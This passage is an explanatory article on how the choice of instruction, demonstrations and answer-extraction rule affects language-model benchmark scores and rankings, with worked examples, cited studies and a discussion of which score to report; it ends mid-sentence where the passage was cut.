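# Choosing the best prompt for each dataset and model, and what the choice does to reported benchmark results

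## How an instruction enters a benchmark score

A large language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. To measure how good a model is at a subject such as high-school mathematics or law, researchers use a benchmark, which consists of a dataset of questions with known answers and a procedure for putting the questions to the model and marking its answers. The result is usually a single percentage. The model receives each question as part of a prompt, which is the whole text given to it, and whoever runs the benchmark has to choose the rest of that text. Most prompts contain an instruction, which tells the model what to do and how to answer. Many also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples. Changing the instruction often changes the percentage, sometimes by a lot, even though the model and the questions stay the same.

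The difficulty is fairly recent, because until about 2020 people usually got a language model to do a task by training it further on thousands of examples. Then Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from an instruction and a handful of demonstrations, with no further training. People wrote these prompts by hand. Later that year, *AutoPrompt* (2020) described a program whose prompts beat manual ones, and *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) called finding the right prompt an art and judged hand-written prompts likely to be suboptimal. By 2022 language models were writing the instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), one model proposes a pool of instructions and a search keeps the one that scores highest. Prompt optimisers are programs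 that write, test and revise prompts to raise a score without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). From 2024 on, researchers also debated what evaluators should report. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, called for scoring models on many wordings of an instruction instead of one. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes prompt design as "part of the evaluation, not a neutral wrapper around it".

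### One question, from dataset to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. One of its mathematics questions asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The dataset contains the question, the four options and the correct letter, C.

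The evaluator first builds a prompt. The one in the paper opens with the instruction "The following are multiple choice questions about high school mathematics." Two demonstrations follow, one about the length of a list of numbers and one about a sum of powers of *i*, each with its options and the correct letter. The daps question comes last, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The instruction describes the questions without saying how to answer them, and the demonstrations show that the answer should be a single letter.

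The model then computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Answer extraction is the rule that turns this output into an answer to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of just four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the most probable as the model's answer. If the correct answer was C, a model could put most of its probability on a different word and still get the point, as long as C was the most probable of the four.

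A more common method now is to let the model write a reply and then search it for a letter, so the instruction also has to specify the answer's format. For two multiple-choice tests since dropped from the firm's main index, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* used no demonstrations and asked for a last line consisting of "Answer:" and the letter. A program searched for that pattern and, if it found nothing, tried eight looser patterns in turn. It took the last match in the reply, in case the model had corrected itself.

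The evaluator then marks the answer 1 if the extracted letter is C and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these marks over all the questions. If the evaluator runs each question several times, every attempt goes into the average.

The rule for extracting an answer from a model's reply can change a score more than most differences between models do. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three rules to mark the same replies by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a conventional "####" marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.6%, because in some replies it picked up an intermediate step of the working.

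The instruction and the extraction rule also depend on each other. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a model that began its reply by copying the list of options. The extraction rule took the first option letter in the reply, which was the A at the top of the copied list. A different instruction might have prevented the copying and raised the score without making the model any better at cybersecurity.

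### The same task in other words

There are many ways to pose a four-option question. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) gives several that people wrote for the same dataset. Applied to the daps question, two of them come out roughly like this:

- "Here's a problem to solve", then the question, then "Among the 4 following options, which is the correct answer?" and the lettered options.
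- "I am hesitating between 4 options", a request for help in choosing, then the question and a plain list of possibilities with no letters.

A person would give the same answer to both wordings. For a model, the second wording changes the form of the answer as well as the tone, because there is no letter to reply with, so the rule for extracting the answer must also change.

Even a one-word edit can change a score. Mizrahi and colleagues tested instructions to write a word that does not contain a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. These models are small by current standards, and the example is among the starkest in the paper, but it shows that the same edit can help one model and hurt another. The order of demonstrations can also affect scores. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the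 same five demonstrations in five different orders, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and got scores from 35.8% to 69.8%.

A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its score changes when the prompt is reworded without changing the task. Researchers often measure such variation by the standard deviation of the scores. In *InstructEval*, for example, Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023) compute it over 16 random choices or orderings of the demonstrations.

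So a score belongs to a combination of three things, and it helps to write it as S(m, d, p): the score of model m on dataset d under prompt p. Everything in the prompt counts as part of p, down to the punctuation. The extraction rule stays fixed in the background. What an evaluator actually measures is an average over n questions,

Ŝ(m, d, p) = (1/n) × Σ J(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the extracted one, and J is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The hat marks a measurement. The true S, without the hat, is the average the model would reach over an endless supply of questions of the kind that d contains.

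### Why the best prompt can only be estimated

For a fixed model and dataset, the best prompt is the p with the highest true score:

p* = argmax over p of S(m, d, p).

*C-MOP* (2026), which presents a prompt optimiser, defines its target this way but, like all such work, has to estimate it by averaging over samples of questions.

An instruction can be worded in endless ways, so in practice someone draws up a candidate pool, the set of instructions or whole prompts to choose from. Instruction selection means choosing one candidate from that pool for a given model and dataset. Mizrahi and colleagues had about 240 usable paraphrases per task for one benchmark and 175 for another, which is a large pool by most standards. But the best of 240 candidates may not be close to the best possible instruction, and there is no way to tell from the pool alone.

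The other obstacle is that there are few labelled examples, meaning questions with known answers. If an instruction's true score is 70%, its measured score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so an instruction that is truly three points better than another can easily score lower. The error grows with fewer examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested choosing prompts using only the few labelled examples that the task provides. The chosen prompts were only marginally better than random picks, and much worse than prompts chosen with a large held-out set. Earlier work had often used such large sets, which made few-example methods look stronger than they were.

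The labelled examples used to choose a prompt should not also be used to compute the reported score. Those used for the choice form the selection set, which papers often call the validation or development set. The test set consists of separate labelled examples used only for the score. MMLU comes already divided, with five questions per subject for demonstrations, 1,540 in total for choices such as this one (about 27 per subject), and 14,079 for the test. Where they could, Brown and colleagues tried a few different numbers of demonstrations on the development set, then ran the best on the test set.

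In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search over edited prompts raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 40% to 80% on the selection set, but only from 20% to 50% on the test set. Reporting the 80% would overstate the test result by thirty points. The paper attributes the smaller test gain to overfitting, meaning that the search fitted the prompt to the particular examples used to score it. Overfitting can account for at most ten of the thirty points, because accuracy was already twenty points higher on the selection set before the search began.

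### Comparing models under one prompt or several

Anyone comparing several models must also decide whether to give them all the same instruction. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) scored many models with HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and gave nearly all of them the same instruction and the same five demonstrations per subject. This produces a shared-instruction score, which is a model's score under the same instruction as every other model compared. They had to make some exceptions. For example, Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences, so they added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt.

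The alternative is a tuned score, a model's score under an instruction chosen for that model. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* for using tuned scores when picking a model for an application, since a company would adapt the prompt to whichever model it bought. Companies often do something in between, called prompt transfer, where they reuse a prompt chosen for one model or dataset on another.

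The choice of prompt can change which model ranks first. Mai and Liang describe how Google compared its Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% with an elaborate method in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-4's reported 86.4% came from an ordinary prompt with five demonstrations. With that kind of prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which would have put it behind GPT-4.

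To say how far two whole rankings agree, researchers use a rank correlation, a number from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). A real case appears in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, which compares MMLU scores from HELM with scores from an early-2023 version of another program, EleutherAI's Harness. Here are three of the models:

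| Model | HELM score | HELM rank | Harness score | Harness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 1 | 48.8% | 2 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 2 | 45.7% | 3 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 3 | 52.7% | 1 |

Kendall's tau compares the models in pairs. Both programs rank LLaMA-65B above LLaMA-30B, so that pair agrees. The two pairs that include Falcon-40B disagree. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6ΣD² / (k(k² − 1)), where D is a model's difference in rank and k is the number of models. The differences are 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

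With so few models, either number is unstable. Three models without ties allow only four values of tau, and moving one model can take it from strong agreement to disagreement. Over all eight models that Hugging Face tested, 25 of 28 pairs agree and tau is 0.79. Wording alone does not explain the reshuffle, because the scoring differed too. The Harness left out the opening line that names the subject, and it compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, whereas HELM checked the letter the model produced. A related statistic, Kendall's W, measures agreement among many rankings at once and runs from 0 to 1.

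This raises two questions. The first is how to find a good p for a given m and d with a limited number of labelled examples. The second is what one can still infer about the model from S(m, d, p) when p was chosen to raise the score.

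## Why the best instruction differs between models and datasets

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on one dataset under two instructions and gets these scores:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Model B | 70 | 76 | 73 |
| Average | 75 | 74 | 74.5 |

Model A does best with instruction 1 and model B with instruction 2. A standard way to analyse such a table is to write each score as a sum of four parts:

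S(m, p) = μ + αₘ + βₚ + γₘₚ.

Here μ is the overall average, 74.5. The model effect αₘ is model m's average minus μ, which is +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B. The instruction effect βₚ is instruction p's average minus μ, which is +0.5 for instruction 1 and −0.5 for instruction 2. The interaction γₘₚ is the part of the score left after adding these three terms. Without it, A would score 74.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 76.5 under instruction 1. A scores 80, so the interaction is +3.5. It is also +3.5 for B under instruction 2, and −3.5 in the other two cells.

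Only the interaction can make the best instruction differ between models. When a model switches from instruction 2 to instruction 1, the model effect cancels and its score changes by (β₁ − β₂) + (γₘ₁ − γₘ₂). Without an interaction, this change would be +1 for every model, so instruction 1 would be best for all of them. Here the interaction makes the change 1 + 7 = +8 for A and 1 − 7 = −6 for B, so B does better with instruction 2. If each interaction term had been smaller than 0.5 points in magnitude, instruction 1 would still have been best for both models.

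The order of the models also depends on the interaction. A leads B by 10 points under instruction 1 and trails by 4 under instruction 2, whereas without the interaction it would lead by 3 under either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same argument about the software that surrounds AI agents, which can change the models' scores but not their order if it raises or lowers every score equally.

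The algebra also works with datasets in place of models, and real scores contain interactions of both kinds. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts that varied one grammatical feature at a time and tried them on five models of that period. On SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, LLaMA 30B averaged 83.9% with prompts such as "Might you find this movie review positive?" and 75.5% when "must" replaced "might". OPT 30B did better with "must", averaging 82.9% against 66.0% with "might". The interaction is 6.3 points, nearly twice the one in the example. The effect of phrasing also differed between datasets, although the prompts were the same. LLaMA 30B scored 6.3 points higher with passive than with active phrasing on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but 2.8 points lower on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

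A measured interaction can also be noise. If each of the four scores in the example came from 100 questions, the interaction would have a standard error of about 2.2 points (treating the scores as independent), so an interaction of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions per score, the standard error would be about 0.7 points.

Researchers disagree on how much interactions matter overall. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used three families of prompts and judged that prompts accounted for little of the variation, even counting their interactions with the model. Such estimates depend partly on what counts as a rewording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats two prompts as variants only if they share the task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Most studies use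 a looser definition, and several proposed causes of prompt sensitivity involve features that this definition holds fixed.

### Wording and formats seen in training

The best instruction may differ between models because models work best with wording like that in their training data, which also differs. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Leidinger and colleagues tested it with perplexity, which is lower for text that a model rates as more probable. Familiar wording has low perplexity, so low-perplexity prompts should score higher. On one small set of inference questions, LLaMA 30B did better with high-perplexity prompts (Spearman's rho was 0.46), while OPT 30B did worse with them (−0.59). They found no general pattern across all the models and datasets, and word frequency, word ambiguity and prompt length predicted accuracy no better.

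A more direct test used OPT-IML 30B, a version of OPT that its developers had trained further on written instructions. Most of its training instructions for film reviews contained the word "review". Yet on IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews, the model scored 88.8% with "review" in the instruction and about 93% with the rarer words "appraisal" and "commentary".

Training seems to affect how sensitive a model is to prompt wording. The 17-point gap between "might" and "must" for OPT 30B on SST almost vanished in OPT-IML 30B, which was trained on SST and scored between 92% and 93% with either word. But OPT-IML 30B was also trained on IMDB, and there it averaged 71.3% with prompts phrased as statements and 89.9% with prompts phrased as questions. Training on a dataset therefore did not guarantee steady scores on it, and the wording of the training instructions did not predict which prompt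 would score highest. These models are old, and their successors have been trained on far more varied instructions.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the model. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and each layer of the network recalculates that list. Take two prompts with the same meaning and hidden states h₀ and h₁. When the states are close together, the difference in the log probability of the correct answer, log π, has an approximate upper limit:

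|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If a model moved rewordings of a question towards the same state, the limit would shrink towards zero and the answers would agree. An image classifier that Liu and Chu examined for comparison similarly moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu infer that a model has to learn each wording separately and may learn some better than others. They also found that the template, the fixed text around the question, usually influenced the model's raw output more than the question itself did.

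This explains how a model can be sensitive to wording, but it doesn't predict which wording will do best. The difference can still be small when its upper limit is high. Liu and Chu also made the two hidden states equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell, but this would tend to make the outputs more similar whatever had caused them to differ. All the models they tested had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

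### Step-by-step reasoning and answer labels

Some instructions change how a model works on a question. Models often get more problems right when they write out intermediate steps before answering. An instruction to think step by step will therefore help a model that writes out steps only when asked, but will add little for one that always does. This is an interaction between instruction and model, meaning that the instruction's effect depends on which model receives it.

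The exact wording of such an instruction may not matter much. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identified an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B, a pattern of activity that grows stronger when the model reasons. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, several differently worded requests for reasoning activated it strongly. A fake version, which asked for words like "First" and "Next" but no actual working, activated it less than a plain request for the answer. The paper treats the feature as a sign that the model is reasoning, not that its answer will be right.

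In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) turned off the thinking phase of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, in which the models generate text before answering. Accuracy on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. An instruction that leads a model to skip its reasoning could therefore lower its score, even if the rest of the wording is good.

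Models can also prefer certain answer labels regardless of the question. According to Leidinger and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that models overused labels that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in training text. For example, if most of the demonstrations are answered "yes", the model leans towards "yes" on the next question. Zhao and colleagues estimated this preference by giving the model dummy examples with no content, then adjusted the label probabilities until they favoured no label on those examples.

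A preference for certain labels would make the best prompt depend on the model, because new labels would help some models and hurt others. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that relabelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Label preference might explain the reversal, but so might a marking rule that handles numbers poorly. Newer models may have weaker label preferences. When Ku shuffled the answer options for eight reasoning models, accuracy hardly changed, though shuffling would expose a preference for a particular letter.

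### Replies that the marker cannot read

Hua and colleagues tested how much prompt sensitivity comes from errors in scoring the answers. They ran four small open models and three commercial models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. Some multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and several specified a set phrase for the answer, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice.

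They then marked the results in two ways. For the multiple-choice tests, the usual rule compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. This can go wrong when the template asks for a set phrase, because a model that complies will begin its reply with "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point may poorly predict which one it would go on to name. The alternative was to let the model write its reply and have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare it with the correct answer.

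The difference was large for Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Under the fixed rule, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, which is chance, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With a model as the marker, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also says that accuracy still varied by 0.17 under the model marker. Twelve scores that far apart must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the 0.17 is probably a slip for 0.017.) With a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of the twelve templates could beat the average one by less than two percentage points.

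The ranking of models also became steadier across templates. Hua and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between the model rankings for every pair of templates and averaged the results. The table gives these averages for the four open models, and the results of a check in which people marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mean rho, fixed rule | Mean rho, model as marker | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
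|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On multiple-choice questions, the model used as a marker is unlikely to be too generous or to favour certain kinds of reply, because the majority verdict of human checkers agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. On ARC-Challenge, the average rho for all seven models was about the same with GPT-4o-mini as the marker (0.96) as with Gemini (0.95).

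Using a model as the marker isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the fixed rule already recognised mathematically equal expressions, and both methods gave an average rho of 0.96. The steadiness also doesn't come from newer models being more robust. With Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, the model marker cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, because the fixed rule had marked many correct answers wrong.

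Researchers who find a large gap between two instructions should check the replies before attributing the gap to the wording. If the lower-scoring instruction produced correct answers in a form the extraction rule missed, a better rule would close the gap. It would also remove a false interaction between instruction and model, which arises because models phrase their replies differently and a rigid rule penalises some more than others.

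### Differences that remain under careful marking

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their results support this for average scores under paraphrased templates, but considerable sensitivity remains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still changed often, with an average rank correlation (rho) of only 0.50. Part of this may be chance, because the test has just 198 questions and a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores.

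Individual answers also changed much more than averages did, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. When people marked the answers, Gemma-2 got the same mark with all 12 templates on only 52% of the GPQA questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where its average barely moved, 14% of the questions had a different mark under at least one template. Such changes have little effect on a benchmark score, but they are a problem for someone who needs a reliable answer to a particular question.

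Other studies have found wording effects that marking cannot explain. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how often models chose an answer that the prompt endorsed. On 48 items in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase lowered this rate for Qwen3-8B from 70.8% to 4.2%, even though the marker could read every reply. The result comes from one small model and a small sample, and the study measured deference to the user instead of accuracy. Still, it shows that a paraphrase can change which answer a model chooses as well as how it phrases that answer.

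*When Stability Fails* (2026) gives evidence that randomness in a model's output does not fully explain why the best instruction differs. The researchers gave models the same list of genes and asked for a ranked top 20, using two prompts with similar meanings. The two top-20 lists were nearly identical for some models but hardly overlapped for others. The disagreement persisted even where repeated runs of each prompt produced very stable lists.

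Paraphrases are also a milder test than the text people actually type. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of edit that leave the correct answer unchanged, including typos and spacing errors, stray characters around the prompt ("padding"), added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks, without demonstrations. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

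| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst edit of its kind, so a typical edit did less harm. The paraphrase column mostly agrees with Hua and colleagues, except for GPT-5. Typos hurt all four models by similar amounts, but the effect of padding depended mostly on the model. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points and GPT-5's by less than one. Some of that loss could again come from how answers were marked, because the models had to reply with a letter and a stray quotation mark at the end of a prompt may change how a reply begins.

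When a prompt edit lowers some models' scores more than others', it can change their ranking. Among the six open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, a single type of edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were small. When prompts contained no demonstrations, the average Spearman's rho between the rankings before and after the edit was about 0.9 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation, and about 0.65 for quotation marks or newlines added as padding.

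*Brittlebench* also separates hard questions from unstable ones. Let Y be the mark, 1 or 0, for one model on one question under one version of the prompt. The variance of Y over all questions and versions has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions of the average mark + average variance within a question.

A question adds nothing to the second part if the model gets it right under every version, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if the model gets it right under half of them. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so these shares also include any randomness in the replies and are upper limits on the effect of the edits. The shares fit the pattern in Hua and colleagues' data, where individual answers changed far more than the averages did.

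### Reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered without much reasoning. A model that reasons at length before every answer might be less sensitive to the instruction's wording, because it reasons without being told to and has more chance to work out what an oddly worded prompt means.

Ku's LSAT experiment supports this. The eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions under three instructions. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and gave it a method, and the third asked for a single letter only. No model showed a statistically significant overall difference between them. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could also show that every difference between two instructions was smaller than 2 percentage points. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly worse on the logical reasoning questions under the expert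 instruction.

The strongest models scored between 97% and 99%, so no instruction could help them much. High scores can't fully explain why the choice of instruction made little difference, because QwQ-32B stayed within 0.1 points of 93.2% and a much smaller model stayed between 56.6% and 57.9%. But the small models' results were too noisy to rule out differences of 2 points.

The same experiment shows that a short test can easily suggest prompt sensitivity that isn't there. On a separate LSAT with only 77 questions, a small reasoning model based on Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three instructions. The difference was statistically significant, and asking for a single letter appeared to give a 17-point advantage over the lowest-scoring instruction. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

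The results in *Brittlebench* are less encouraging. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on prompts edited to include typos, omit function words (such as "the") or add extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average loss caused by the edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Another model, which graded the written reasoning, also scored it lower when the prompts had been edited.

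The two studies changed different parts of the prompt, which could explain much of their disagreement. Ku rewrote the instruction and left the questions intact, whereas *Brittlebench* damaged the text that the model had to reason about. Reasoning may make the choice of instruction less important without protecting the model from a garbled question. The GPT-5 results in *Brittlebench* don't settle whether reasoning offers that protection, because the model ran with minimal reasoning. One law test is also limited evidence that instructions no longer matter to reasoning models in general.

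### Moving a prompt to another model or dataset

How well a prompt transfers depends on the size of the instruction effect relative to the interaction. In the example at the start, instruction 1 is best for model A, but reusing it on model B lowers B's score by six points. If instruction 1 had been much better on average and the interaction small, it would have worked well for both. Studies of transfer have reached quite different conclusions, partly because they transferred different kinds of prompt and measured success differently.

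The oldest results are the most discouraging. Leidinger and colleagues found that the best prompt for OPT-IML 1.3B on IMDB was "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." It gave 97.6% accuracy on IMDB but barely better than chance on SST, although the task on both datasets is to judge whether a film review is positive. Moving the best prompt from one model to another often lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on these two datasets, and by more than 5 on BoolQ and the small inference set. The prompts were short and had no demonstrations, and scoring only compared the probabilities of fixed answer words ("yes" and "no" for film reviews). With this scoring, a wording that makes a model answer "yes" for nearly every review would score close to chance, so a preference for one label may explain some of the large drops.

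With newer models and longer prompts, the losses are much smaller. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA, a prompt optimiser in which a language model revises the prompt after reading feedback on its mistakes, for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used the hardest part of ANLI, where a model must say whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They then tested each model on 400 questions with the prompts GEPA had written for the other ten, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy under the original prompt.

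A borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across the 110 combinations. Most combinations showed no change or a loss, and moving prompts between two models could help in one direction and hurt in the other. The models gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the questions, so only about 38 of the 400 answers changed in a typical combination. The accuracy change for a single combination therefore has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, which makes the average more informative than any single result.

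Chlenski and colleagues take this as a sign that a prompt fitted to one model's mistakes doesn't generally fix another's, which would mean that GEPA's revisions had no instruction effect large enough to help models in general. Luck may also have contributed. GEPA worked with batches of 20 questions, and a revision that did well on one batch by chance wouldn't help any other model.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) report the most favourable results. Their program removes pieces of a prompt's demonstrations for as long as the model's output stays the same. The task was to turn descriptions of Python functions into logical expressions. They shortened the prompt separately for each of six open models, then ran each shortened prompt on the other five.

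When the models were set to give their most probable output, 22 of the 30 transfers produced usable expressions, which matched the output of the full prompt 78.1% of the time on average. When some randomness was allowed, 28 produced usable expressions, with an average match of 75.1%. Counting the failed transfers as zero lowers the averages to about 57% and 70%.

The shortest prompts generally worked worst on other models. Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens of the demonstrations to reproduce its own output, but that version averaged around 49% on the other models. The version for Gemma-2 9B kept about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7%. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that heavy cutting removes material that one model doesn't need but others do. With the most probable output, the 63 tokens left for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on no other model. With some randomness, its shortened prompt had 97 tokens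 and worked on all five. The study used only two test inputs, so the exact percentages could differ on a broader task.

These results seem to conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of prompts. The shortened prompts still contained parts of worked examples, including the labels and symbols that the output had to use, and any capable model can copy a format from an example. GEPA's prompts came from a search for improvements on one particular model, and Leidinger and colleagues' best prompts were single sentences that happened to suit one model and dataset. The standards of success differ even more. Alfageeh and colleagues counted a transfer as perfect if the new model's output matched its output with the full prompt, whereas Chlenski and colleagues measured whether the new model became more accurate than it already was. A prompt could score 100% on the first test and bring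 no gain on the second. Someone who has changed models and wants to keep an old prompt needs to compare it with the best prompt they could find for the new model, and neither study's test includes that comparison.

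## Deciding which score to report: one instruction, the average or the best

An evaluator who tries several instructions on a model gets several scores, but a results table usually has room for only one. The right one to report depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to settle this before they run anything. It says they should always mark the models' answers by the same rules, but whether to also give every model the same prompt depends on their purpose.

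Suppose two models take a test under a pool of four instructions:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 4 | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| Model B | 76 | 75 | 74 | 73 | 74.5 | 73 | 76 |

Model A wins by 6 points under instruction 1, and by the same 6 points if each model gets its best instruction. Model B wins by 4.5 points on the average and by 15 on the worst score. For a pool P of K instructions, one of which is a fixed choice p₀, the four quantities are:

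- fixed: S(m, d, p₀)
- average: (1/K) × Σ S(m, d, p), summed over all p in P
- worst: the minimum of S(m, d, p) over P
- best: the maximum of S(m, d, p) over P

Each suits a different purpose:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Quantity | Higher score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How do the models compare on a test that others can repeat? | Fixed | A, under instruction 1 |
| How well will a model do for someone who writes casually? | Average | B |
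| How bad could it get where failure is costly? | Worst | B |
| How well will it do once a developer has tuned the instruction? | Best, checked on new questions | A |
| Could a skilled person get dangerous help from it? | Best, as a lower bound | A, which makes A the greater worry |

### The 2024 case for many instructions

The idea of choosing which score to report based on its use comes largely from Mizrahi and colleagues, who first measured how misleading results from a single instruction can be. They used 39 tasks: ten simple language tasks from LMENTRY, such as writing a word without a given letter, and a more varied set from BIG-bench Hard (15 tasks) and BIG-bench Lite (14 tasks).

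For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases in three ways: rewording the benchmark's own instruction, describing the task and then writing instructions from the description, and working through three separate calls, one of which used solved examples. A member of the team read every paraphrase and kept 90% of those for LMENTRY and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of them and agreed with the first on more than 90%. By the paper's totals, that left about 219 instructions per LMENTRY task and 147 per BIG-bench Hard task. The paper gives 240 and 175 usable paraphrases per task, but those figures match its totals before filtering. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand.

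Sixteen open models with up to 15 billion parameters answered 100 questions per instruction, though only the 11 largest were tested on BIG-bench Hard. Four OpenAI models were given a smaller test.

Different instructions often ranked the models differently. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically, ran from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On 15 of these 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance will explain much of the disagreement in the most extreme pair, because 147 paraphrases form more than 10,000 pairs and each score comes from only 100 questions. But chance can't explain everything, since the instructions produced statistically significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

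They then proposed three metrics, with accuracy written as a number from 0 to 1. MaxP is the best score over the pool and AvgP is the average. The third, the combined performance score, multiplies the best score by a "saturation" term that shrinks as the average falls further below the best:

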